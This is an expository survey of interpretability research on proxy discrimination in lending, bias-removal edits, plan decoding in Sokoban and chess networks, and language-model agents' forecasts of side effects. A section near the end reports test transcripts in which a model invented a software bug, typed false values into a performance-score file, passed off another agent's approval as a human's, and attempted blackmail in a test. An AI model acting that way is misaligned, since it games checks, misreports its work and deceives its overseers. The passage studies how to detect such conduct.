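The proof also holds only if the rule about women is true. An appendix to the same paper gives the example of Hawa, a single woman who wants to buy a car. If she is a real applicant, the rule is false and Yahya's explanation no longer identifies him as a man. Even a complete proof about the network therefore relies on facts about who applies for loans. The method is a proof of concept, and ten yes-or-no features allow only 1,024 possible applicants.

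### Measuring how much a feature reveals

Lenders often use correlations or similar averages to check their input columns before training a model. Sharma (2026) argues in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that an average can hide a small set of values that reveals group membership. In one simulation, the correlation between a feature and a group was only 0.02, but members of the group made up about 91% of the people within a narrow range of that feature, compared with 20% of the population.

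His test divides a feature's values into regions, finds the share of group members in each, and flags the feature if the largest share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the required strength of evidence, expressed as a ratio of odds. In the lending example, π is 50% and group B makes up 80% of applicants in the south. The odds that a southern applicant belongs to group B are therefore 4 to 1 instead of even, a ratio of 4. With B = 3, the threshold is 75% and the test flags the postcode, but with B = 19, the threshold is 95% and it does not. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, B = 19 gives a threshold of only 37%, so the test can also find proxies for rare groups.

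Instead of deleting a flagged feature, Sharma also proposes training a second model to correct each person's value, using their other features, until no region reveals too much. In Californian census data, people whose recorded race was "some other race alone" were 11.7% of the population but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold for B = 3. Deleting education lowered an income classifier's score from 0.896 to 0.887, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one setting, the correction cut the largest share from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

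This test measures only the first half of proxy use. It doesn't use the model at all, so it would flag the preferred bank branch in the table above even though the lender's model doesn't rely on it. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. All of his experiments used simulated or public data.

### Removing a direction from a neural network

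Researchers look for group information in a neural network's activations, because the network has no component labelled "lives in the north". The same two tests apply here. A probe measures association, and an intervention on the direction it finds measures influence. Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to look for dictionary entries that respond differently to the two groups, then switch those entries off.

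By 2024 researchers were removing unwanted features from classifiers in this way, and doing so has since become a standard test of autoencoders. In a common benchmark, researchers switch off a few of the autoencoder's entries and measure whether a classifier stops relying on a misleading correlation while still doing its intended task.

The method matters more now that language models can screen job applicants. Researchers test these models as they have long tested employers, by submitting the same CV with details changed to suggest a different race or gender. Early studies found that simply telling the model not to discriminate worked well. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding information about the company's culture or an instruction to be highly selective. Race and gender bias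 of up to 12% then appeared in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests. An earlier benchmark cited in the paper found bias against male candidates, so the bias does not always run in the direction people expect.

These results weaken the case for testing behaviour alone. An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have approved the models, and no auditor can try every description of a company. If an internal edit removes race and gender information before the model can use it, the edit might also work on prompts that nobody tested.

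One such edit is *affine editing*. If u is a direction of length one that represents gender, and h is the activation vector, the edited vector is

h − (h·u)u + cu

The first two terms delete the gender component, as in amnesic probing, and the last sets it to a fixed value c for everyone. For example, if the component averages 3 for men's CVs and 1 for women's, setting c to 2 gives every CV the same typical value. Deleting the component would set it to 0, a value the later layers may rarely have received and may handle badly.

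Editing a model to reduce bias can also reduce its accuracy. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, though in a model that matches images with text, not one used for hiring or lending. They tried to remove gender from the model's representations of celebrities' faces. The table gives the gender imbalance in the images it retrieved (lower is better) and its score for recognising hair colour in the group where it did worst (0.5 is guessing).

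| Edit | Gender imbalance | Hair-colour score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Switch off autoencoder entries related to gender | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Remove a direction built from those entries | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Remove a modified direction chosen to protect accuracy | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The edit that preserved accuracy removed only about 30% of the imbalance. The choice of entries also mattered. The second row uses the entries whose values differed most between images of men and women. When the researchers instead switched off entries chosen with a linear probe, the imbalance rose to 0.260, more than twice what it was with no edit. Their headline 3.2-fold improvement is relative to that higher figure. They also warn that they did not address a known problem in which reducing one bias makes another worse.

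In hiring and lending, a proxy may be spread through everything an applicant writes. Sharma recounts a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. A 2026 study found that this kind of bias increased when a model compared texts in different dialects side by side. An auditor who changed only the names on CVs would miss this bias. Sharma suggests screening inputs for dialect signals and rewriting them in standard English, but he has not tested this, and rewriting could change what an applicant meant.

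### What a regulator gains from a short explanation

A regulator may not be able to examine a lender's whole model, because it is too complex or because the lender wants to keep it secret. The regulator could respond by allowing only simple models, or by allowing complex models and regulating a short summary of each one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these two approaches.

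The study used about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. A lender's model predicts repayment from 518 variables, none of which is race or ethnicity, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. Like the lender, the regulator wants accurate scores, but it also wants a smaller gap between minority and other applicants. The regulator summarises the model by fitting a linear regression of its scores on just five variables. It then prescribes the five coefficients and lets the lender choose everything the regression leaves out.

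The results depend on which five variables the regulator chooses. A *general* explanation uses the variables that best predict repayment, which also account for most of the model's behaviour. A *targeted* explanation uses the variables that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with no regulation | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
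| Simple, with only five variables | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

Both regulated complex models were more accurate than the simple one and had smaller gaps. The general explanation worked partly by limiting how much past missed payments could affect the scores. Their coefficient in the regression fell from 0.256 to 0.143.

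Blattner and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, when this approach is better for the regulator than requiring simple models. It is better if five variables can capture the *difference* between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's more closely than they can capture the regulator's model itself. A regulator therefore has to know what it is worried about before it chooses an explanation. The most informative summary of the whole model was not the best one for finding disparities.

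The advantage was less clear in their second application, where the regulator worried about recessions. The targeted explanation reduced the lender's error in a simulated downturn from 0.178 to 0.156, but raised it in normal times from 0.093 to 0.125. A simple model chosen by the lender had an error of 0.104 in normal times, though it did worse in the downturn.

This is good evidence that regulators can achieve a lot with partial information, but we can learn little from it about reading a model's internals, because the regression needs only the model's inputs and scores, not its weights. The study also simulated approvals among people who had already obtained a card, and inferred minority status from names and addresses.

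### Proxies that a search can miss or misjudge

Information about an applicant's group may be spread over many features that each predict it only weakly. Suppose 25 features each match the group 60% of the time, with independent errors. Each has a ratio of odds of only 1.5, so all 25 would pass Sharma's test even with B = 3. But a majority vote among them would identify the group about 85% of the time, more often than the postcode does.

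Datta and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their search, which can miss many weak proxies that together have a large influence. Testing every combination of parts would close the gap, but a large model has too many combinations to check. A probe is better suited to finding such proxies because it combines many activations. But removing the direction it finds may leave a second copy of the proxy information elsewhere in the model.

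A feature that one analyst finds may also be absent from the next analyst's results. The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting point and on how much data it sees. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on one language model with a reference run on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of features closely matched a feature in the reference run, and after 50 million, 29% did. Both autoencoders still reconstructed the activations well enough to preserve most of the language model's behaviour. A regulator who prohibited the use of a particular feature might therefore be unable to find it in another company's audit of the same model.

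The instability may matter less for removing bias than for naming features. According to earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite, the features that change between runs carry little predictive information and lie in groups of directions that recur. Removing a whole direction or group of directions is therefore probably more reproducible than switching off a single entry.

Even the group labels can be unreliable. US lenders rarely know applicants' race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma shows how to adjust his threshold to account for errors in these estimates, but the adjustment fails if the feature being tested was used to make the estimate, as can happen with postcode, the most familiar proxy.

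Finally, a proxy may be a legitimate reason for a decision. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on Japanese credit applications without the gender column, and the tree first split applicants by whether they had a job. Joblessness was associated with gender in those records, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan. Similarly, credit scores in the United States differ between racial groups, and lenders generally accept their use. The two tests cannot distinguish these cases from postcode discrimination, so under the definition a person must decide, whom Datta and colleagues call a "normative judgment oracle".

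### From a proxy to a harm

Proxy use is different from harm. In the same work, Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. Their definition therefore depends on how the calculation is written. Two programs could make the same decision about every applicant, and the search could find proxy use in only one of them. Sonna and Grastien similarly prove that a biased and an unbiased model can make the same decision about every person who actually exists, so real applicants would fare equally well under either model.

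Finding a proxy shows an analyst where to look. In the lending example, the model approves the 240 applicants with middling incomes only if they live in the north. If 120 of them come from each group and are spread across the city like the rest of their group, the model approves 96 from group A and 24 from group B, a gap of 14.4 percentage points between two groups of 500. Calculating this requires both the model's rule and a count of where each group's applicants live.

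The model does not show what happens to the 96 members of group B whom it refuses. They lose little more than the time it takes to apply again if another bank offers them the same loan on the same terms, but they may get no loan at all if every bank in the city has bought the same model. Some of them might have defaulted, and for them a refusal could be better than an approval.

The lender cannot settle this from its own records, because it knows who repaid only among the people it approved. It could approve a random sample of the 96 and wait to see who repays, or ask another lender that had approved similar people. Blattner and colleagues point out that such outcomes arrive late and may reflect a bad economy instead of a bad model, so they also recommend checking models before deployment.

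## Reading an agent's plans from its activations

A lender's model scores an application and has no further part in the outcome. Other systems make a series of decisions, each of which changes the options for the next. Training may favour agents of this kind that work out in advance where their actions will lead. Their activations might then contain a forecast that an analyst could read before the consequences occur. The best evidence for this comes from two games, Sokoban and chess.

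### The standard of proof

Suppose an analyst can predict from a warehouse robot's activations that it will reach the loading door in ten moves. The robot may have computed a route to the door. But if it takes every parcel there, the analyst could have made the same prediction from a floor plan. And, as with any probe, the information may be present but unused. Ruling out these alternatives takes three kinds of evidence:

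1. A probe can predict the future event from the agent's activations.
2. The same kind of probe does much worse on a suitable baseline, such as the raw input or the activations of an untrained network.
3. Changing the activations that represent the event changes the agent's behaviour in the expected way, while a random change of similar size does not.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent is planning only if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Evaluation is the hardest part to demonstrate, because an agent could store a single route and follow it without checking where it leads.

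### A box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player moves around walls on a grid of 64 squares and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Bush and colleagues trained a neural network to solve box-pushing puzzles by trial and error over 250 million steps. It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle, and lost 0.01 at every step. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves. It still solved 97.3% of new puzzles. Each of its three main layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. The researchers call these updates *ticks*.

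They guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Each square's correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers recorded whole games and labelled the squares afterwards. If the agent first pushes a box off a square at move 40, moving it right, the label for that square is "right" at every earlier move.

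Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would look accurate. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines how often a predicted label is correct with the share of true cases the probe finds. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the average F1 score over the five labels, so each direction counts as much as "never".

| What the probe receives | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
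|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A three-by-three block of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Final-layer activations for one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Final-layer activations for a three-by-three block | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat because one square shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target, while the network has already combined information from many squares. The larger block is a fairer comparison, but it also falls far short. The gap shows that the agent had computed something the probe could not compute on its own, though that computation might be simpler than planning.

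The results also depended on guessing the right format for the plan. The researchers tested whether the agent stored a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes for those actions used the whole board's activations and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they beat their baseline only slightly. An analyst who had tried only this format might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

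### Plans that change with more computation

To see how the plans developed, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks passed. In individual puzzles, the researchers saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met.

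They also built puzzles with a trap. One box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but seals the corridor. With a short corridor, the agent solved at least half of these puzzles without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to do as well, as one would expect if it searched backward from the far end.

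The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from selected examples, which show that it revises plans but not how often. In several examples, a decoded plan sent two boxes to the same target and then changed so that one went elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some puzzles but not in others.

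A decoded plan can fail to predict what happens. In one experiment, researchers gave the network boards without the agent, where no box could ever move, and routes from boxes to targets still appeared in the activations.

### Changing the plan

A linear probe learns a vector *w* for each label. To make the agent represent a square as "never", for example, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" to the activations *g* at that square:

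g′ = g + w

The researchers designed 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. The researchers added "never" to squares on the short path and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. In another 200 puzzles, they did the same for a box that the agent could push along a short or a long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle the long way.

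| Layer changed | Long path for the agent: probe's vectors | Random vectors | Long route for a box: probe's vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the representations affect behaviour, particularly in the third layer. The comparison with random vectors is necessary because some arbitrary disturbances also drove the agent off the short path. Random vectors succeeded in about 30% of cases in most columns, and their success varied widely from one random set to another. In the first layer, the advantage over random vectors for box routes is therefore much less impressive than the 56.2% figure alone suggests.

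The researchers also tested the agent on another 200 puzzles with blocked corridors, and it failed every one unless it had extra time. When they added suitable directions to its activations, it solved many of them without the extra time.

Causal tests of this sort are harder to devise than probes. For *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the Sokoban network and the question of whether it planned, but not the published results. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did better at decoding future actions than at changing them, and they missed the search from both ends. (Chung also worked on the original study.)

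### Two turns ahead in chess

The Sokoban study followed an earlier finding about Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through possible moves, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied only the network that suggests moves, which examines a position once and assigns a probability to each legal move. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead, the one Leela should make after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

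The 92% applies to carefully selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, since there was no reason to expect a network that had missed the right continuation to represent it internally. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

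To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In one layer, copying the square where the later move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move would land, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55.

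*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the search to the fifth and seventh moves of a sequence, counting both players' moves, with the current move as the first. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh move their accuracy was low but still better than on a random network. The results also varied with the type of position. One component mattered greatly when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, but much less in other positions.

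Cruz found that Leela also considers alternative continuations. In puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other.

The evidence that Leela represents its opponent's moves is weaker. Probes could recover some information about them, but disrupting the square of a separate reply had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice in any type of puzzle. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been obvious. Still, an analyst looking for side effects would mostly want to know how other people will respond, and the causal evidence from chess is about the network's own later moves.

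### When the network finds the win and plays something else

A network can also compute the right continuation without acting on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, stopped Leela's computation after each layer and converted the activations into a move. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different move. Using selection rules close to those of the earlier study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

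The researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed and a middle layer had found the right move by luck. They found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles. Probes predicted the move two turns ahead with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and disrupting that move's square again made the correct first move less likely. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

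The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned general preference for safe moves, which serves the network well in ordinary games. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

That is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but it does not isolate the cause. Aggressive play tends to work in puzzles, and in a general set of 10,000, the same shift also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The network gained 519 puzzles from the shift but lost 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers have not identified exactly how the prior works, and they ran their causal tests on one network.

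The training objective probably did not cause these errors. Leela's designers train the network to match the results of a longer search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network also has a second output that predicts who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose, so the network's estimate of the consequences disagreed with its decision.

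### A decoded plan as a forecast

If an analyst had known the winning line in all 32,249 puzzles and predicted that Leela would play it whenever the network had found it, the analyst would have been wrong in 27% of the puzzles. The researchers selected these puzzles, so the error rate doesn't apply to ordinary chess, but it is too high to assume that a decoded plan will become an action.

The Sokoban probes give more direct evidence about forecasting than the chess probes, because their labels record what the agent later did, whereas the chess labels record the best moves, which Leela might not play. An analyst who wants to forecast behaviour therefore needs to test a probe against behaviour, including in unusual situations where a general habit might conflict with the plan.

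Suppose the middle layers of a freight agent represent a route through a village, but its later layers nearly always favour motorways. An analyst who read only the middle layers would wrongly predict lorries in the village. The opposite error is more serious. The analyst might find an accurate prediction that a route would block an ambulance station and assume that the agent would avoid that route, although nothing in the later layers made it do so.

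For a single decision, the analyst can compare the plan with the output before anyone acts on it. This comparison may still not show what will happen, because other software may process the network's output before it has any effect. For example, with enough search, the full Leela chess engine found the winning moves that its network had overridden. A month-long plan is harder to check because the agent will compute many more outputs during that month, from inputs that do not exist yet.

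### What games have and markets lack

Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and preliminary evidence of it in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Chess and Sokoban share four advantages that commercial systems only partly have.

| Advantage | Freight system | Trading system |
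|---|---|---|
| Complete, fixed rules | Has road maps and lorry capacities, but no rules for how customers and rivals will react | Has the exchange's rules, but not other traders' strategies or borrowing limits |
| A short horizon | A delivery takes days, but a shop that loses its supplier may close months later | A trade takes moments, but the forced selling it sets off may last for days |
| Known correct answers | Has records of the routes it chose, but not of what the others would have caused | Sees the price after its trade, but not what the price would have been without it |
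| A score that rewards predicting the consequence | Covers its own fuel and late deliveries, but not delays to other people | Covers its own profit, but not other funds' losses |

Because Sokoban's rules are complete, the researchers could also check what they had decoded by letting the agent play on and seeing where the boxes went. They could therefore have learned the consequences without reading its activations. In a market, nobody can play out the future in advance, so an internal forecast would be more useful but much harder to verify.

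The last row of the table matters most for side effects. In Sokoban, an agent that places a box badly can't earn the 10 points for finishing, so training rewards any computation that helps it avoid that mistake. Training doesn't reward a freight agent in this way for representing other people's delays, just as it didn't reward the pharmacy chain's model for representing hospital patients.

Suppose a freight agent books so many of a region's lorries that a food bank cannot hire one. To train a probe to detect this from the agent's activations, an analyst would need records of when the food bank went without a lorry, which only the food bank has. If the probe worked, the analyst would have to check whether the number of lorries booked predicted these shortages equally well. Changing the representation the probe detects would probably not change the bookings, because using information about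 the food bank would not improve the agent's score. The probe could still serve as an alarm until a rival firm began hiring from the same lorry owners and much smaller bookings left the food bank without a lorry.

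## What language-model agents internally predict about consequences

A freight agent trained only on its own deliveries is unlikely to have an internal representation of food banks. An agent built on a language model is more likely to have one, because developers first train such models on a vast amount of text, some of it about food banks, shortages and hoarding. It can also write out its reasoning before it acts, so some of its predictions may be in plain English.

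Suppose an agent of this kind buys saline for a chain of private clinics. The regional wholesaler has 1,000 bags, the agent orders 800, and a hospice that needs 300 gets only 200. An analyst could look for a prediction of this shortage in three ways:

- The analyst could search the agent's reasoning text for a sentence such as "this will leave other buyers short".
- A probe could decode the shortage from the agent's activations, whether or not the agent wrote about it.
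- An intervention on that representation could show whether it affects the order for 800 bags.

An agent might write down a prediction and order 800 bags anyway, or its activations might contain a forecast that it never wrote down. Written and internal predictions therefore need separate evidence.

### Predictions in the reasoning text

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, describes training models to predict how a computer system will respond to an action. The training covered seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on single predictions and then, without further training, gave it tasks in which it had to act. Its success rate on one set of terminal tasks rose from 33% to 40%.

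To see whether the model's forecasts had also improved, the researchers searched its reasoning text for explicit predictions and compared each with the terminal's actual response. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% afterwards.

In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. The untrained model wrote that the server checked recipients after routing, so a new routing rule would fix the problem. That was wrong, and the model tried one routing change after another until it ran out of time. After training, it wrote that the server checked recipients first, so it added the list to the valid recipients and completed the task.

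*Qwen-AgentWorld* presents the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction led to better actions. The mail-server case fits that account, but training could have improved the predictions and the actions separately. The percentages cover only turns in which the model wrote a prediction, and those may be different turns before and after training.

The predictions were also about what the agent would see next. For the saline agent, that is the wholesaler's confirmation of 800 bags. The agent could predict every confirmation correctly without writing anything about the hospice.

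### Predictions decoded from activations

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for predictions that a model does not write down. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, to write plans for stacking blocks and flying packages between cities. The models that wrote only actions solved about 99% of new problems of the same size.

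The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. One kind of probe predicted whether the rules allowed the action, with an F1 score close to the maximum of 1. Other probes predicted what would be true after the action. They were almost perfect at predicting whether the arm that moves the blocks would be empty, but poor at predicting which block would be on top of which. In the delivery problems, they scored lowest on the location of a package, the consequence a freight company would care about most. Some of this unevenness may come from the probes' training data, in which some facts were nearly always false.

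Emami and colleagues also checked whether each model gave every allowed action a higher output probability than every forbidden one. The table shows how often this was true for models that wrote only actions.

| Plans used for fine-tuning | Block stacking | Package delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Random allowed moves | 80% | 82% |
| Random allowed moves that never return to an earlier position | 36% | 33% |
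| Efficient plans from a standard solver | 9% | 4% |

The probes for allowed actions scored close to 1 in every row, so a model's activations can contain a distinction that its output probabilities barely reflect. This makes sense because training a model on efficient plans doesn't teach it to suggest other moves, even if the rules allow them.

Training used problems with at most five blocks. On problems with six to ten blocks, the models trained on random moves never reached the goal, yet probes could still separate allowed actions from forbidden ones. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used the information the probes found.

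### Predictions that change the output

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count something as planning only if there is evidence that the model uses a feature encoding a word or symbol it will write later. Subtracting that feature at an earlier point must change the next word, change at least one word in between and stop the later word from appearing.

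They applied this test to a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 60 programming tasks it could solve. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python labels "1" because it counts from zero. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the later "1" was already active. After they subtracted that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its tests.

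The model planned in 13 of the tasks and improvised in 11, and the method left the other 36 unclassified. In some of the unclassified tasks, subtracting a feature had turned the output into nonsense, which revealed little about whether the model had planned. Planning in one model is also weak evidence of planning in another. Earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, chose a rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet. Nainani and colleagues found no sign that Gemma did so when it completed the same couplet.

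A plan can affect the output and still be wrong. On a task about a mathematical sequence, an earlier version of Gemma without instruction training had features for both the correct formula and an incorrect one, but wrote the incorrect one. Suppressing a feature for the incorrect formula led the model to give the correct answer.

These plans concern text that the model is about to write. Anthropic researchers have developed a method that covers more of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ they calculate

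J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the activation vector at that layer and h(final) is the last layer's vector at the same position in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector affects the second, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation vector by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of what that activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

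When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the list although the model never wrote it. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on two larger models.

Another experiment shows why reading a representation is not enough. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations.

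| Task | "Spanish" readable from the activations | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | The answer changes to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | The answer changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | The model still writes in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | The answer stays the same |

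The results were similar across eight passages. In the same way, "shortage" might be readable from the saline agent's activations and affect what the agent writes about the market without affecting how many bags it orders.

### Signs that a model represents its own action as wrong

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on transcripts from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text mentioned any deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In a third, the model had a second agent approve its action and treated this as a human's approval. "Fraud"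 appeared as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

This is suggestive evidence that a model can represent an action as improper while taking it. But these are selected transcripts, and single words are hard to interpret. "Fake" presumably referred to the invented bug in one transcript, but in a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, it seems to have meant that the situation was fake. Recognising the test had apparently helped restrain the model, because attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13 when the researchers removed that word and related ones from the activations.

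An internal objection may also have no effect. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as one side of a trade-off between animal welfare and cheap food. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases.

The lens mostly finds concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might miss a well-practised bad behaviour. Side effects are a further difficulty because the action that causes them can be ordinary work. Buying 800 bags of saline for a client is not obviously wrong in the way that inventing a bug is, so "unsafe" would not appear in the lens unless the model had already worked out what would happen to the hospice.

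### When a model would represent the wider economy

As with the pharmacy chain's model, training on the clinics' costs rewards only representations that help lower those costs. Representing other buyers' demand can help because that demand affects next week's stock and price. The agent might therefore represent the hospice's 300 bags as a reason to expect higher prices without representing patients going without treatment.

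According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its world. Capable agents therefore probably make some internal forecasts. But a purchasing agent could do all its tasks well without tracking what happens to the hospice, so the proof gives little reason to expect it to forecast that.

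General training text is a more likely source. A model trained on news reports and economics textbooks can probably explain that a large order from a limited stock leaves less for everyone else. To apply this to a particular order, the model needs current facts. If saline runs short in one week out of 20 and the agent has no information about the wholesaler's stock, its best forecast is a 5% chance of a shortage every week, including the week when the hospice runs short.

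Developers could also train an agent to consider other people. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted tasks with a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it on answers based on ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared in the lens. Removing these words largely reversed the improvement. Similar training might make a purchasing agent consider other buyers, but it would not give the agent data on how much saline the wholesaler had.

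### Four agents that place the same order

Suppose that, in separate cases, four agents each order 800 of a wholesaler's 1,000 bags, and each order leaves a hospice 100 bags short. For each agent, an analyst has trained a probe on past orders, labeled using the wholesaler's records of which orders left other buyers short.

| What the agent represents | Likely reading from the probe | What the analyst could conclude |
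|---|---|---|
| The shortage, correctly | Shortage | The activations contain the information, but it may not affect the order |
| Plenty of stock, because its stock list is a week old | No shortage | The agent probably expects no shortage, which may be false |
| General economics, but nothing about this order's effects | No shortage | The agent is not applying what it could explain if asked |
| Nothing relevant | No shortage, or a guess based on the order's size | Nothing about the hospice |

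The last column assumes that the analyst already knows what the agent represents. The analyst could not learn this from the reading alone, because a reading of "no shortage" is likely for three of the four agents, and also for an agent whose wholesaler really has plenty.

If the probe correctly detects that the agent expects a shortage, the analyst could remove the direction the probe found and see how the order changes. A rise to 900 bags would suggest that the agent had been ordering less because it expected a shortage, while a fall to 600 would suggest that it had been ordering more for that reason, which is hoarding.

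If the agent relied on the old stock list, a probe that read its forecast accurately would be wrong about whether the hospice would run short. A probe trained on actual shortages could make a different error. If the activations contain the list's date, the probe might learn that shortages often follow old lists, and correctly predict a shortage that the agent did not. Its output would then be wrong as a reading of the agent's forecast.

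If the analyst asks an agent whether its order would leave anyone short, the agent might answer correctly using general knowledge that it did not use when placing the order. But the question may have prompted the agent to make the prediction. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked only for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but the label "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it was asked what part of speech came next, the label appeared at three points in the same passage. A correct answer from the saline agent would therefore show that it could have predicted the shortage, but not that it did so when it placed the order.

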